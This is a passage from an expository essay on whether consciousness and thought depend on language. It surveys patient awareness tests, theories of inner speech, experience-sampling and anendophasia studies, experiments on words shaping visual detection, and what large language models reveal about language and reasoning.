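A conscious patient with global aphasia would fail for a more basic reason. She would hear the instruction to imagine tennis but wouldn't understand it, and her scan might look the same as that of a patient who experienced nothing. Someone with global aphasia who can move can at least show what she wants. Block points out that a few people must have had both aphasia and nearly total paralysis, and he sees no reason to think that their conscious states would "magically disappear". The brain test doesn't require speech or movement, but it does require language, so the 60 patients who passed provide no evidence about whether consciousness can exist without language.

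### Looking for awareness without asking

Some tests for awareness don't require the patient to follow instructions. In one, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and record the electrical response. The response is usually simple in dreamless sleep, but in a waking brain it spreads to many areas and differs between them. Researchers measure this complexity by how much a computer can compress the recording, since simple or repetitive patterns compress more.

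Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) first tested 150 people who could say, at the time or after waking, whether they had been having experiences. They chose a cutoff score that separated conscious from unconscious states, then tested patients who couldn't report anything. Of 43 in a vegetative state, nine scored in the conscious range, which a patient could do without understanding language.

Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) showed people a pattern moving in a different direction in each eye and, as in the monkey experiment, used their eye movements to track which one they saw from moment to moment. When people had to report each switch between the patterns, areas at the front of the brain were active. When they just watched, most of that activity disappeared, while activity further back remained. Much of the frontal activity had apparently come from reporting.

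Gutfreund's complaint about the monkey experiments applies here too, since all these measures began with people's reports. Block uses a patient called G.K. to explain why this reliance on reports is hard to avoid. G.K. doesn't notice a face on his left if there is something else on his right, yet the brain area that responds to faces is almost as active when he denies seeing the face as when he reports it. Perhaps he experiences the face without knowing it, or perhaps activity in that area produces an experience only when the systems that let him report it take part. In either case, he would say he saw no face.

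A measure of awareness developed from people's reports can still be useful for patients who can't report anything. Doctors learned to read X-rays partly by examining people who could say where it hurt, and can now find a broken bone in a baby. Block would point out that awareness is different, because some people think being able to report an experience is part of having it, while nobody thinks being able to complain is part of having a broken bone. He argues that scientists can still decide whether reportability is part of experience by asking which view best explains the findings of psychology and neuroscience together.

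The claim about language is easier to test than Block's puzzle. In Frässle's experiment, people's command of language stayed the same while the pattern they saw kept changing, so their eye movements tracked something other than whether they had language. The evidence from the magnetic pulse is less clear, because people in dreamless sleep are not using language either. Researchers could check this directly by trying the pulse on people with global aphasia who are awake and plainly want things. If they scored as high as other waking adults, the measure would not depend on language, and doctors would have more reason to trust it in patients who can neither speak nor understand.

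## Inner speech and the belief that we think in words

A woman reading about a heatwave says silently to herself, "The world is getting warmer." If asked what she was thinking, she would probably repeat the sentence. It's natural to assume that the sentence was her thought, not just a way of expressing it. Carruthers (1996), in *Language, Thought and Consciousness*, defends this assumption for much of our conscious thinking. He contrasts it with the view that people think in some other medium and use language only to communicate the results. He offers his view as the best explanation of the evidence but doesn't claim to have proved it.

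### Carruthers's argument

Carruthers starts from something that people notice about their own minds, which is that much of their conscious thinking seems to consist of sentences. His argument is about *propositional* thoughts, such as the thought that ripe apples can be either red or green. He accepts that an engineer may think by picturing how parts fit together, but no picture could by itself express the thought about apples. In the chapter *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, he argues roughly as follows:

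1. A thought is conscious only if the thinker can go on to think about it and knows of it directly, without having to infer it.
2. People know directly which sentences they have just imagined. The woman can think "The world is getting warmer" and then "That may have been too hasty".
3. People don't have this direct knowledge of any propositional thought that isn't in words.
4. So if people have conscious propositional thoughts at all, those thoughts are imagined sentences.

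Someone can imagine a squeaky voice saying "Grass is purple" without believing it, so imagining a sentence isn't enough for thinking it. According to Carruthers, whether an imagined sentence is a judgement depends on its causes and effects. The woman's sentence leads her to think that she should use less fuel, and later she walks to work. He claims that if she had not imagined the sentence, she would not have drawn that conclusion or acted on it.

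Carruthers objects to the suggestion that people think in mentalese and put their thoughts into English to help remember them. He says that people also talk to themselves when they are daydreaming and have nothing to remember. He also argues that the English sentence would then be only a sign of a hidden thought, which the thinker would have to work out from the sentence. None of our propositional thoughts would be conscious, though we ordinarily believe that some are. He says "a draw is all that I need in order to win," because he thinks we should keep this common-sense belief unless a rival explanation is better.

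The weak point is step 3, because some people report conscious thoughts without words. In one of Carruthers's examples, a woman in a supermarket was looking at a box of cereal and wondering, wordlessly, whether to buy it. Carruthers suggests she inferred this from where she was looking and what she knew about her habits, so quickly that it felt like direct knowledge. He cites experiments in which people chose between identical items, tended to pick the one on the right, and then praised its quality. But those people were wrong about why they had made a choice, like the split-brain patient who explained the shovel by talking about a chicken shed, whereas the woman was reporting what she was wondering.

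Carruthers's weaker thesis is that people, given the way their minds are built, can have conscious propositional thoughts only in a public language, though they might have the same thoughts unconsciously in mentalese. His stronger thesis adds that some thoughts require a public language even when they're unconscious. He argues that otherwise the mind would have to store many concepts twice, once in English and once in mentalese. Both theses are about human minds, and he allows that another species might think consciously without language.

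### How Carruthers changed his mind

On Carruthers's 1996 theory, a mental image is conscious only if the person can have conscious thoughts about it, and humans need language for such thoughts. Carruthers accepted that humans therefore need language to have conscious images. This means a chimpanzee might have conscious images while a human without language had none. He counted deaf children's invented signs as language, so he could say that Keller had conscious images before Sullivan arrived.

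By 2002 he held that the faculty for thinking about minds is independent of language, which removed his reason for thinking that human experience depends on words. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) he concluded that judgements and decisions are never conscious. Suppose the woman says to herself, "I'll walk to work." A real decision would settle what she will do, but these words lead to action only if she takes them as a commitment and wants to keep it. That step is unconscious, so the sentence she is conscious of isn't the decision.

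Carruthers had already conceded in 1996 that people can't always tell by introspection whether an imagined sentence expresses a judgement. If they have to interpret their own silent sentences, they know their verbal thoughts no more directly than the woman in the supermarket knew her wordless ones. He still thought that inner speech affects how people reason, but he no longer thought it was the reasoning itself.

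### Jackendoff's explanation of why thought seems verbal

The linguist Ray Jackendoff has long held that thought is unconscious and that people become aware of it through language. Suppose a woman says to herself, "The world is getting warmer." The sentence has an English word order, a rhythm and a pronunciation. A Finnish speaker could have the same thought without any of these, so they aren't part of the thought. But they are what the woman notices when she pays attention to her thinking, and on Jackendoff's view she mistakes the words for the thinking because she isn't conscious of the thinking itself.

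This explains how a person could make the inference from ubiquity on their own, even if no researcher asked them to describe their thoughts. Jaynes's flashlight finds only what is lit, and on Jackendoff's account, words do much to make thoughts noticeable. If a propositional thought becomes noticeable mainly by being put into words, nearly every such thought that people notice will contain words, even if the words didn't produce it.

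Jackendoff's account and Carruthers's original view both predict that people who examine their own thinking will find sentences, so finding them supports neither over the other. The patients with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., provide better evidence. They could discover hidden rules after losing most of their grammar, as Jackendoff would expect if such thoughts are expressed in language but not made of it. Carruthers could reply that their reasoning was unconscious or used images, though G.S. drew diagrams of the rules for other people.

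Jackendoff thinks language helps people think by letting them direct their attention to particular parts of a thought. Once the woman has put her thought into words, she can pick out "warmer" and ask, "Warmer than when?" In *On Language and Consciousness* (1996), the philosopher Ralph Ellis argues that this conflicts with Jackendoff's claim that consciousness is a by-product of the unconscious processes that do the real thinking. Ellis says people can use language to direct their attention only to what they are conscious of, so if that attention helps them think, consciousness does too.

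Jackendoff could answer that attention works on the brain processes underlying the words, and that awareness of the words is a further effect. Ellis's second argument against this is that if consciousness were a by-product separable from the brain's physical processes, it would not be physical, and if it is inseparable from them, it causes whatever they cause. But a physical thing can have physical by-products that don't cause what it causes. A walker's shadow is physical, for example, but it doesn't open the gates the walker opens. Ellis would have to show that consciousness is the same thing as the brain process, not just that the two always occur together.

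Even if Ellis is right, that would show only that consciousness helps people think, not that words make them conscious. Jackendoff's explanation of why people mistake words for thoughts doesn't depend on consciousness being a by-product.

### Do people need words to think about their thoughts?

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts that much thinking happens without language, but he argues that we need language to think consciously about a thought. Someone who asks whether her evidence supports a belief has to hold the belief in mind in a form that shows how its parts fit together. Bermúdez argues that images don't show this structure and that people aren't conscious of mentalese, so he concludes that the belief must be held as a sentence of a natural language, usually in inner speech. He applies the argument to judging one's own reasoning and to working out what other people believe.

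Bernués and Jorba (2025), in *Bermúdez’s view on inner speech*, reply partly with experiments on young children. Inner speech is usually thought to develop at about age six or seven. In a study by Gardier and Geurten, children aged two and a half to four and a half took a memory test and pointed to a picture of a confident or doubtful character to show how sure they were. They could also ask for a clue when they thought they needed one. Bernués and Jorba take this to be conscious thinking about one's own thinking. But a child might point to the doubtful character because she feels hesitant, without examining the structure of any thought. Children of this age can also talk aloud, as Bernués and Jorba acknowledge.

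Experiments in which adults speak while doing a task avoid some of these problems. Evans and Brooks asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from premises while repeating a sequence of numbers aloud. They did no worse than people who stayed silent, and they were faster. Forgeot d'Arc and Ramus had adults watch silent cartoons and choose the right ending while repeating a stream of words as they heard it. Repeating the words made them worse at the task in general but didn't specifically impair their understanding of what the characters believed. The cartoon experiment is the better test of Bermúdez's claim because it involves thinking about thoughts, which judging an argument about triangles may not require. The participants might still have said a few words silently to themselves, but they are unlikely to have formed the full sentences he has in mind.

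Bernués and Jorba also present a dilemma. Inner speech is often abbreviated, so "supermarket!" can stand for "I need to get to the supermarket before it closes". Bermúdez says that unconscious processes determine what an ambiguous silent sentence means. If so, they could presumably do the same for a single word, and the full sentence would be unnecessary. If the words themselves must display the structure of the thought, even full sentences often fail, because English grammar can hide logical structure. People would need to recite something like logical formulas, which hardly anyone does.

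Bermúdez's argument is about evaluating thoughts, which requires attention to how they are built. Noticing that one's foot hurts doesn't seem to require that. So the argument doesn't seem to show that a person without inner speech would feel nothing, even if Rosenthal is right that a state is conscious only when its owner has a thought about it.

### A beeper that goes off at random

All these arguments are more plausible if inner speech is nearly always present, and many people assume it is. They may be generalising from their own experience. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, found that people with more inner speech guessed that a larger share of the population thinks in the form of a conversation.

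The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has spent decades studying how often inner speech occurs. In his method, *descriptive experience sampling*, people carry a beeper that goes off at random during the day. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later helps them describe it without assuming that it took any particular form. According to Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue*, Hurlburt says that inner speaking occurs in roughly a quarter of samples.

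The other three quarters include images, feelings and sensations, such as noticing the colour of someone's shirt, and what Hurlburt calls *unsymbolised thinking*, a definite thought that seems to have no words or images. For example, one participant was wondering whether her friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck. Nedergaard and Lupyan report that such thinking appears in about 22% of samples, and that people range from almost constant inner speech to none.

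One quarter is the share of moments, not of thoughts, and many of the other moments may contain no propositional thinking. People may also forget faint words before they can write them down. But many of Hurlburt's participants start out believing they talk to themselves constantly, and find after careful interviews that they rarely do. They also have to describe everything in words, which should make them more likely to report words than to miss them.

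Unsymbolised thinking may still use language unconsciously. Carruthers suggested that the brain might prepare a sentence without giving it an imagined sound. Beeper reports therefore can't show that a thought was independent of language. But they are good evidence that consciousness doesn't consist of inner speech, since most people are conscious without it for most of the day.

### People with little inner speech

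Nedergaard and Lupyan tested whether people who report little inner speech also perform differently. They drew their participants from 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire, which asked, for example, whether they silently talk problems over with themselves. They recruited 47 people who scored near the top for inner speech and 46 who scored near the bottom.

All of them did four tasks. They memorised lists of five words, judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed, alternated between adding and subtracting three, and decided whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

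| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech | Did inner speech predict the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall unrelated words in order (out of 5) | 4.19 | 3.69 | Yes, across all the lists |
| Recall similar-sounding words in order (out of 5) | 3.43 | 3.02 | Yes, across all the lists |
| Recognise rhymes with similar spelling, such as "sock" and "clock" | 92.0% | 84.5% | Yes |
| Recognise rhymes with different spelling, such as "drawer" and "door" | 83.8% | 77.8% | Yes |
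| Switch between adding and subtracting with no reminder | 94.6% | 93.2% | No |
| Judge silhouettes correctly | 95.6% | 95.5% | No |

Inner speech didn't reliably predict how fast people judged rhymes or switched between sums. People took longer to tell two cats apart than to tell a cat from a dog, and the difference was the same whatever their level of inner speech.

On the memory and rhyming tasks, the gap disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud. This suggests that speech helped, whether silent or audible. But participants chose whether to talk, and only 13 of the 46 with little inner speech did so in the memory task, so the comparison is weak. Other methods may work just as well for switching between tasks. Some participants tapped with the index finger for one task and the middle finger for the other, Nedergaard told the University of Copenhagen (2024).

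Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name *anendophasia* for a lack of inner speech, but many people in their low group reported having some. In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), Lind calls the test results an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech completely. Hurlburt comments on both papers in *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example* (2026). He argues that anendophasia concerns what people experience and is not a theoretical construct, and he distinguishes the fidelity of a description from the validity of a measure. A questionnaire score can predict how well someone rhymes and still be a poor description of their inner experience. The obvious next step is to repeat the tests with people whose beeper samples contain no inner speech.

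Silent rhyming is also an imperfect measure. *Inner Speech*, a 2015 review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, points out that people may judge rhymes by spelling instead of sound. Using pictures makes this harder, though someone could still imagine the written words. But there is evidence that the task requires something beyond ordinary speech. *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia* (Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues, 2015) reports patients who could name objects aloud and recognise rhymes they heard, but were severely impaired at judging rhymes silently.

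Inner speech is not the same as language. The people in Nedergaard and Lupyan's low group had little inner speech but could read, talk and follow instructions, so their experiences can't show what consciousness is like without language. They still did most of the tested tasks about as well as other people. Inner speech seems to help most when people have to keep words in mind or compare how they sound. The low group did somewhat worse on these tasks but could still do them, recalling most of the words and recognising most of the rhymes.

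The tests didn't measure how vividly anyone saw the pictures or how bored they felt by the sums, and a worse memory for word lists is no reason to think someone feels less. Inner speech may matter more for reflective self-consciousness. People in the low group said they rehearsed future conversations or went back over past ones much less often, and doing so is one way to think about your own life. But they may do some of this in images or feelings, and they had to reflect on their own thinking to report that it contained few words.

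## Experiments in which words change what people see

Other experiments test whether words change what people see, which Nedergaard and Lupyan's tests didn't measure. In some of them, people who have just heard the name of a pictured object see the picture when they would otherwise have missed it.

### The Sapir-Whorf hypothesis

In the first half of the twentieth century, the American linguists Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf suggested that the language people speak shapes how they see the world, an idea that became known as the *Sapir-Whorf hypothesis*. In its strong form, language determines thought, so people can't think what their language can't express. In its weak form, language only influences thought, for example by making some distinctions quicker to draw or easier to remember.

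Colour is the usual test, because wavelengths of light vary smoothly but languages divide them differently. Tarahumara, an indigenous language of Mexico, has one word covering both green and blue. On Whorf's view, English speakers see separate green and blue bands in a rainbow because they learned two words, and someone with one word would see a single band. *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* rejects this explanation, on the grounds that cells in the eye and brain divide the spectrum before anyone names the colours. According to *Chromatic Perceptual Learning but No Category Effects without Linguistic Input*, infants respond to some colour categories before they know any colour words.

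The patients who can reason despite severe aphasia also count against the strong form. Even if it were true, someone who couldn't think of green and blue as different colours might still see both.

### The name of a hidden picture

Researchers can hide a picture by showing it to one eye while showing rapidly changing patterns to the other. The person sees only the patterns at first, sometimes for minutes. In *Language can boost otherwise unseen objects into visual awareness* (2013), Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward played people one of three sounds before each trial, which were the name of the hidden picture, such as "pumpkin", the name of something else, or a burst of noise. People then had to say whether they saw any picture at all, but not what it was. Compared with noise, the right name improved detection and the wrong name made it worse.

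People who had just heard "pumpkin" may only have been more willing to say yes. To check this, researchers include trials with no picture. A yes is a *hit* if there is a picture and a *false alarm* if there isn't. Suppose a woman does 100 trials of each kind after hearing noise, and another 100 of each after hearing the right name. The table shows two ways the name could raise her hits from 50 to 69.

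| What she heard | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50 | 16 | 1.0 |
| The name, if it only makes her readier to say yes | 69 | 31 | 1.0 |
| The name, if it helps her tell a picture from no picture | 69 | 16 | 1.5 |

The last column comes from the formula:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5, 31% becomes about −0.5 and 16% becomes about −1. In the second row, d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, the same as after noise, so the extra hits come only from saying yes more often. In the third row, d′ is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. Lupyan and Ward found that names changed d′, so a greater readiness to say yes can't explain their result.

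Forder, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects*, repeated the experiment and extended it to colour words. People were less sensitive to hidden pictures and coloured discs after a wrong word than after a right one. But the right word gave no clear advantage over noise, so the difference came mainly from the wrong word lowering sensitivity. Paffen, Sahakian and colleagues (2021), in *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness*, used words that did not predict the target, and people still became aware of matching targets sooner.

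The neuroscientist David Cox wondered in National Geographic whether such effects are due to language, since showing a monkey a picture of what to look for might help it just as much. Lupyan and Spivey (2010) had already compared the two kinds of cue in people in *Making the Invisible Visible*. Hearing a letter's name made people more sensitive to a briefly shown letter, but seeing the letter beforehand did not. Words therefore seem to have an advantage over pictures in at least one task, but they aren't the only thing that helps. *Statistical Learning Facilitates Access to Awareness* reports that hidden objects also become visible sooner when people have learned from experience that those objects are likely to appear.

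### Two words for blue

A colour word can affect what people see even if nobody says it during the experiment. In *Native language promotes access to visual consciousness*, Maier and Abdel Rahman (2018) tested speakers of Greek, which has separate basic words for light blue (*galazio*) and dark blue (*ble*) but none that covers both.

Participants watched a stream of 13 shapes, about one every tenth of a second, and looked for a grey semicircle and then a coloured triangle on a background of another shade. People often miss a second target that comes soon after the first, an effect called the *attentional blink*. Afterwards, participants reported which way the triangle had pointed and how clearly they had seen it. The triangle counted as seen if they gave the right direction and reported at least a slight impression of it.

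The table gives the results when the triangle came about 0.28 seconds after the semicircle.

| Native language | Saw light blue against dark blue, or the reverse | Saw light green against dark green, or the reverse | Saw blue against green, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek (28 people) | 62.5% | 59.4% | 64.7% |
| German (29 people) | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.3% |
| Russian (46 people) | 62.5% | 59.6% | 67.8% |

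Russian also has two basic words for blue, while German has one. Greek and Russian speakers saw about three more triangles in every hundred when the shades were blue than when they were green, while German speakers showed no difference. Maier and Abdel Rahman call the effect small. If language made no difference, a gap this large between the groups would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. The Russian result is more convincing than the Greek one alone because the researchers registered their prediction in advance.

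A tendency to say yes can't easily explain these results, because the blue and green triangles came in random order and the questions were about direction, not colour. Greek speakers' brains also responded more strongly to the blue triangles within about 140 milliseconds, and this stronger response went with a better chance of seeing them. The German speakers showed no such difference.

But the groups differed in more than native language. The researchers excluded two Greek and two Russian speakers who sorted the blues into one category, and four German speakers who sorted them into two. How people sort colours may partly depend on how different the colours look to them, so these exclusions could have exaggerated the effect of language. Some of the effect could also have been hidden, because the Greek and Russian speakers lived in Germany and many of them sorted the greens into two categories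 as well.

### Russian blues and verbal interference

In an earlier experiment on the Russian words for blue, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) measured how fast people could tell shades apart (*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*). People saw one blue square above two others and had to pick the lower square that matched it. The wrong square was sometimes in the same Russian category as the right one and sometimes in the other. All three squares stayed in view until the person answered.

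When the shades were close, Russian speakers responded 124 milliseconds faster if the two were in different categories (1,164 milliseconds) than if they were in the same one (1,288). English speakers, who can also divide blues into light and dark but don't have to, showed no clear advantage, and neither did Russian speakers when the shades were further apart.

The researchers then used *verbal interference*, in which people compared colours while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number to keep their language occupied. In another condition, they kept a pattern of black squares in mind, which was about as difficult but didn't involve words. The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared while they rehearsed the number but remained at 108 milliseconds while they remembered the pattern. If years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened their colour vision, rehearsing a number should not have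 removed the advantage. Winawer and colleagues conclude that language affected the comparison as people made it, though they don't know whether it acted on vision or on a later decision.

The choice of words matters in verbal interference tasks. Sun, Gao and Zhang (2019), in *Categorical Perception of Color in Tracking Depends on Language*, found that memorising colour words weakened the effect of colour categories on people's ability to track moving objects, but memorising digits did not. A verbal task can therefore leave the relevant words available. This weakens the evidence from people who reasoned well while repeating numbers, because they may still have been able to use other words.

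In 2006, Aubrey Gilbert and colleagues tested whether language affects one side of vision. *Words help us see and talk* (2006) describes how people saw a ring of coloured squares and had to say which side the odd one out was on. English speakers answered faster if the odd square had a different colour name from the rest, such as a blue square among greens, but only when it was on the right. What people see on the right goes to the left hemisphere, which handles most language. The researchers also found the predicted pattern in a split-brain patient. *The Psychologist* reports that a verbal task removed the advantage on the right but a spatial task did not.

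### When the effects fail to appear

Both results have been hard to replicate. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) list several studies that could not reproduce the effect on the right side of vision. They also repeated the Russian blues experiment with 40 trials per colour pair, where Winawer and colleagues had used four, and found no advantage for pairs from different categories.

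Their first experiment differed from the original because they could reproduce only 15 of the 20 blues and most of their Russian speakers had grown up in the Baltic states with a second language. But a second experiment in Moscow, with people who spoke only Russian or had learned English later, gave a similar result. They were faster across the boundary between light blue and green, but not across the boundary between the two blues.

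Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original advantage came from the colours themselves. People take longer to tell dark blues apart, and the pairs from a single category included the darkest blues. The Russian speakers in the original study were also slower overall, which could have magnified the difference. The darkness of the blues doesn't readily explain why rehearsing a number removed the advantage but remembering a pattern didn't, since it was the same in both conditions. Still, the original result came from few trials and is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

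### Seeing, judging, remembering or attending

Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, deny that any study has shown thoughts, desires or words directly changing how vision works. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that claimed such effects, including reports that wearing a heavy backpack makes hills look steeper. They argue that a few recurring mistakes can explain the reported effects.

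One mistake is to overlook differences in the pictures. In a well-known study, people judged a Black face to be darker than a white one, although both photographs had the same average brightness. Firestone and Scholl blurred the faces until most people thought they belonged to the same race. Those people still judged the picture made from the Black face to be darker, so something other than its perceived race could produce the effect. Martinovic and colleagues offer the same kind of explanation for the Russian blues.

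Another possibility is that words change people's judgements or memories but not what they see. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, recognise a colour they saw moments earlier better when the alternative has a different Berinmo name, but they may just be remembering the name. Winawer and colleagues kept the colours in view to avoid this problem. In Maier and Abdel Rahman's experiment, people didn't answer until the stream had ended, so they might have glimpsed some triangles and forgotten them. The early brain response makes it less likely that forgetting explains the whole effect.

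Sensitivity measures control for a greater readiness to say yes, but they don't rule out every effect on judgement. Someone who has heard "pumpkin" might make better use of faint signs of a round object when deciding whether a picture is there. Her measured sensitivity (d′) would rise even if the picture looked no different to her. In blindsight, a more extreme example, people can answer better than chance about things they say they don't see.

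Hearing "pumpkin" may lead people to attend to round shapes, and attention can determine whether they notice something at all. Firestone and Scholl, who ask whether thought can interfere with the workings of vision, count many such effects as changes in the input to vision, much like moving one's eyes. But words can still affect experience if they do so through attention. If hearing "pumpkin" directs a woman's attention and she then sees a pumpkin she would have missed, the word has changed her experience.

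### Seeing without the word

If the effects on detection are real, hearing a word can determine whether someone sees a faint picture on a particular trial. But the person can see the same picture without hearing the word if the picture is stronger or shown for longer. The flashing patterns usually only delay awareness of the hidden picture, so a word that makes it visible sooner is speeding up awareness that would normally have come anyway.

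The German speakers, who had one basic word for both blues, still saw 58% of the blue triangles at the short interval. At the longer interval, when more shapes came between the semicircle and the triangle, they saw 81% of all triangles, about as many as the Greek and Russian speakers did. The longer interval helped far more than having two words for blue did.

People who hear "pumpkin" may imagine one, but they don't usually see one on an empty screen. *Effects of Language on Visual Perception* (Lupyan, Abdel Rahman and colleagues, 2020) treats language as one kind of prior experience that affects what people detect and recognise, alongside the physical features of what is in front of them. On that view, words modulate visual experience, which is compatible with Block's distinction between cultural influence and cultural creation.

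Everyone in these experiments knew a language, even on trials when they heard only noise, so the experiments can show what a particular word adds but not what seeing would be like for someone who had never learned any words. The two monkeys whose eye movements followed first one competing picture and then the other are better evidence on that point, since they had no name for either picture.

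## What language models show about language, thought and consciousness

Monkeys can follow a picture with their eyes without having a name for it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are close to the opposite case. They produce fluent English but have no animal body and had no childhood. The man in Appleton's story would have had to serve soda water plain to find out what it does by itself, and language models look like the nearest thing we have to language by itself.

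A language model learns mainly by predicting text. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the word that came next in the passage more probable. Nobody gives the model rules of grammar, but after enough adjustments it can continue almost any text grammatically.

Such a system can help to show what language is sufficient for, but not what it is necessary for.

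### Fluent sentences and bad sums

The first models to write well often reasoned badly. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing two kinds of competence. *Formal* competence is getting the language itself right, such as writing "are" and not "is" after "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet". *Functional* competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts and an understanding of other people. The paper bases the distinction on evidence from aphasia and brain scans that the two are separable in people.

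Models did very well on the formal side. One trained on about as much text as a child might hear scored 86% on a grammar test on which people score 89%. On the functional side, OpenAI's GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but had trouble with three-digit ones. Models could also write incoherent passages such as "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown." Mahowald and colleagues warned against assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. In their 2024 revision, they still held that predicting words seemed insufficient for functional competence, though they granted that text alone might in principle teach much of it.

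Language models are no longer bad at arithmetic. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

GPT-3's arithmetic therefore didn't show that a system built on language can't reason. But a system can still be fluent without being able to reason much, as some people with brain damage are. GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences but did no better than chance on a set of reasoning tasks that later models mostly get right.

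### A store of other people's distinctions

The writer Benjamin Riley argued in The Verge that language models only imitate the communicative function of language, citing Fedorenko's work on the brain. In *The Larger Language Mistake*, the blogger rollofthedice2 replies that text can contain information about reasoning even if the brain uses separate networks for language and reasoning. For example, someone who studies enough written proofs can learn to prove things.

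Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) develop a fuller theory in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* They regard a vocabulary as a compressed store of distinctions that earlier speakers found useful. Nearly every child can learn number words, but the trouble Nicaraguan home signers have with quantities above three suggests that hardly anyone could invent such words alone. Each language contains thousands of such abstractions, which people can recombine in sentences to describe anything from a recipe to a scientific result.

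To predict the next word across all that material, a model has to do more than remember which words go together. If a detective story ends with "The murderer was", a model that has kept track of who had a key and who was lying will predict the name better than one that hasn't. Lupyan and colleagues argue that a powerful enough learner therefore recovers much of the structure that produced the text, including causes and effects. They think the same process helps explain human intelligence.

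If their theory is right, an AI system that learned only from nonlinguistic material should manage the kinds of intelligence that animals have, but struggle with analogies or a sophisticated understanding of other minds. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to give nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks to systems trained with and without language. The success of language models can't by itself show that language was essential, because nobody knows how well an equally large system would do if it were trained on some other rich source of information.

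Even if the prediction is right, it is about how a mind acquires certain abilities. A learner that needed language to discover analogy might still have felt warm or cold without language.

### Text, rewards and an inner code

Models that prove theorems don't learn from text prediction alone. Developers also train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers, which *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes as optimising for correct answers. This training resembles practice more than reading. Lupyan and colleagues argue that extra training works only because the model has already learned so much from text. They were writing about a relatively small amount of supervised training, such as examples of how to summarise a document, but their point may well apply to training that rewards correct answers too. If so, the proofs are evidence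 of what models can do with language and practice combined.

The material a model learns from is also different from the mechanisms it uses to solve a problem. Everything a language model does starts and ends with text, so it is an extreme case of how language can look like the source of thought because it is involved in everything. Researchers have to examine a model's internal workings to find out whether the mechanisms that handle grammar also do the reasoning.

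Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, using six models and 46 tasks that covered language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated which of the model's "neurons", its simple internal units, made the difference to the answer. They then disabled the most important 0.1% of these units and tested the model on the other tasks.

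Disabling a language model's neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks, but by less than 0.5% on the remaining tasks. Disabling the neurons for a formal reasoning task lowered accuracy by 32.0% on other formal reasoning tasks and by 3.0% on the rest. A model without its language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before. When the neurons for physical reasoning were disabled instead, the model's sentences were well formed but its conclusions were wrong.

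This looks like the double dissociation researchers hope to find in patients, but the resemblance to aphasia is limited because the models had hardly lost language. They could still read the problems, which were written in words. An earlier study, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), also found a less clear separation. It compared the mechanisms behind ten tasks in five models. The mechanisms for grammar (formal tasks) overlapped little with those for reasoning (functional tasks), but they also overlapped little with each other. The evidence for a separation came from a different test, in which a mechanism for one formal task performed other formal tasks better than functional ones.

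Other work suggests that models partly use a code that belongs to no particular language. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, asked one of its models for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity that represented smallness and the idea of an opposite was the same in all three languages, while other activity put the answer into the right language. Such a code is more like Fodor's mentalese than like English. But Fodor thought a child needs mentalese before learning a language, whereas the model acquired its code from the languages it was trained on.

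Lupyan and colleagues can accept all this. They expect grammar to have specialised machinery, and they say it would be a mistake to conclude that a model's ability to diagnose patients is independent of language. Even if the model's grammar neurons take no part in a diagnosis, it learned medicine from text, so its ability would be a case of developmental dependence.

### Why a model's word is weak evidence

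A correct proof is good evidence of reasoning, but it is evidence of experience only if that kind of reasoning requires experience, which few of the theories in this debate claim. Asking a model whether it has experiences might seem the simplest way to find out.

If a model says "I feel calm today," its answer is almost no evidence either way about whether it feels calm. People have often written sentences like that, mostly because they did feel calm, and a model trained to continue human text would be likely to produce one whether it felt anything or not. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that human text gives models a "playbook" for acting as if they could introspect. Denials are no better as evidence, because developers often train models to deny being conscious.

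People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings. We can still trust what they say, partly because they had feelings before they learned to describe them. Keller kicked her nurse years before she learned the word "angry". We also know that other people have nervous systems like our own. Neither reason applies to a model, so the argument that it has feelings would have to rest entirely on what it says.

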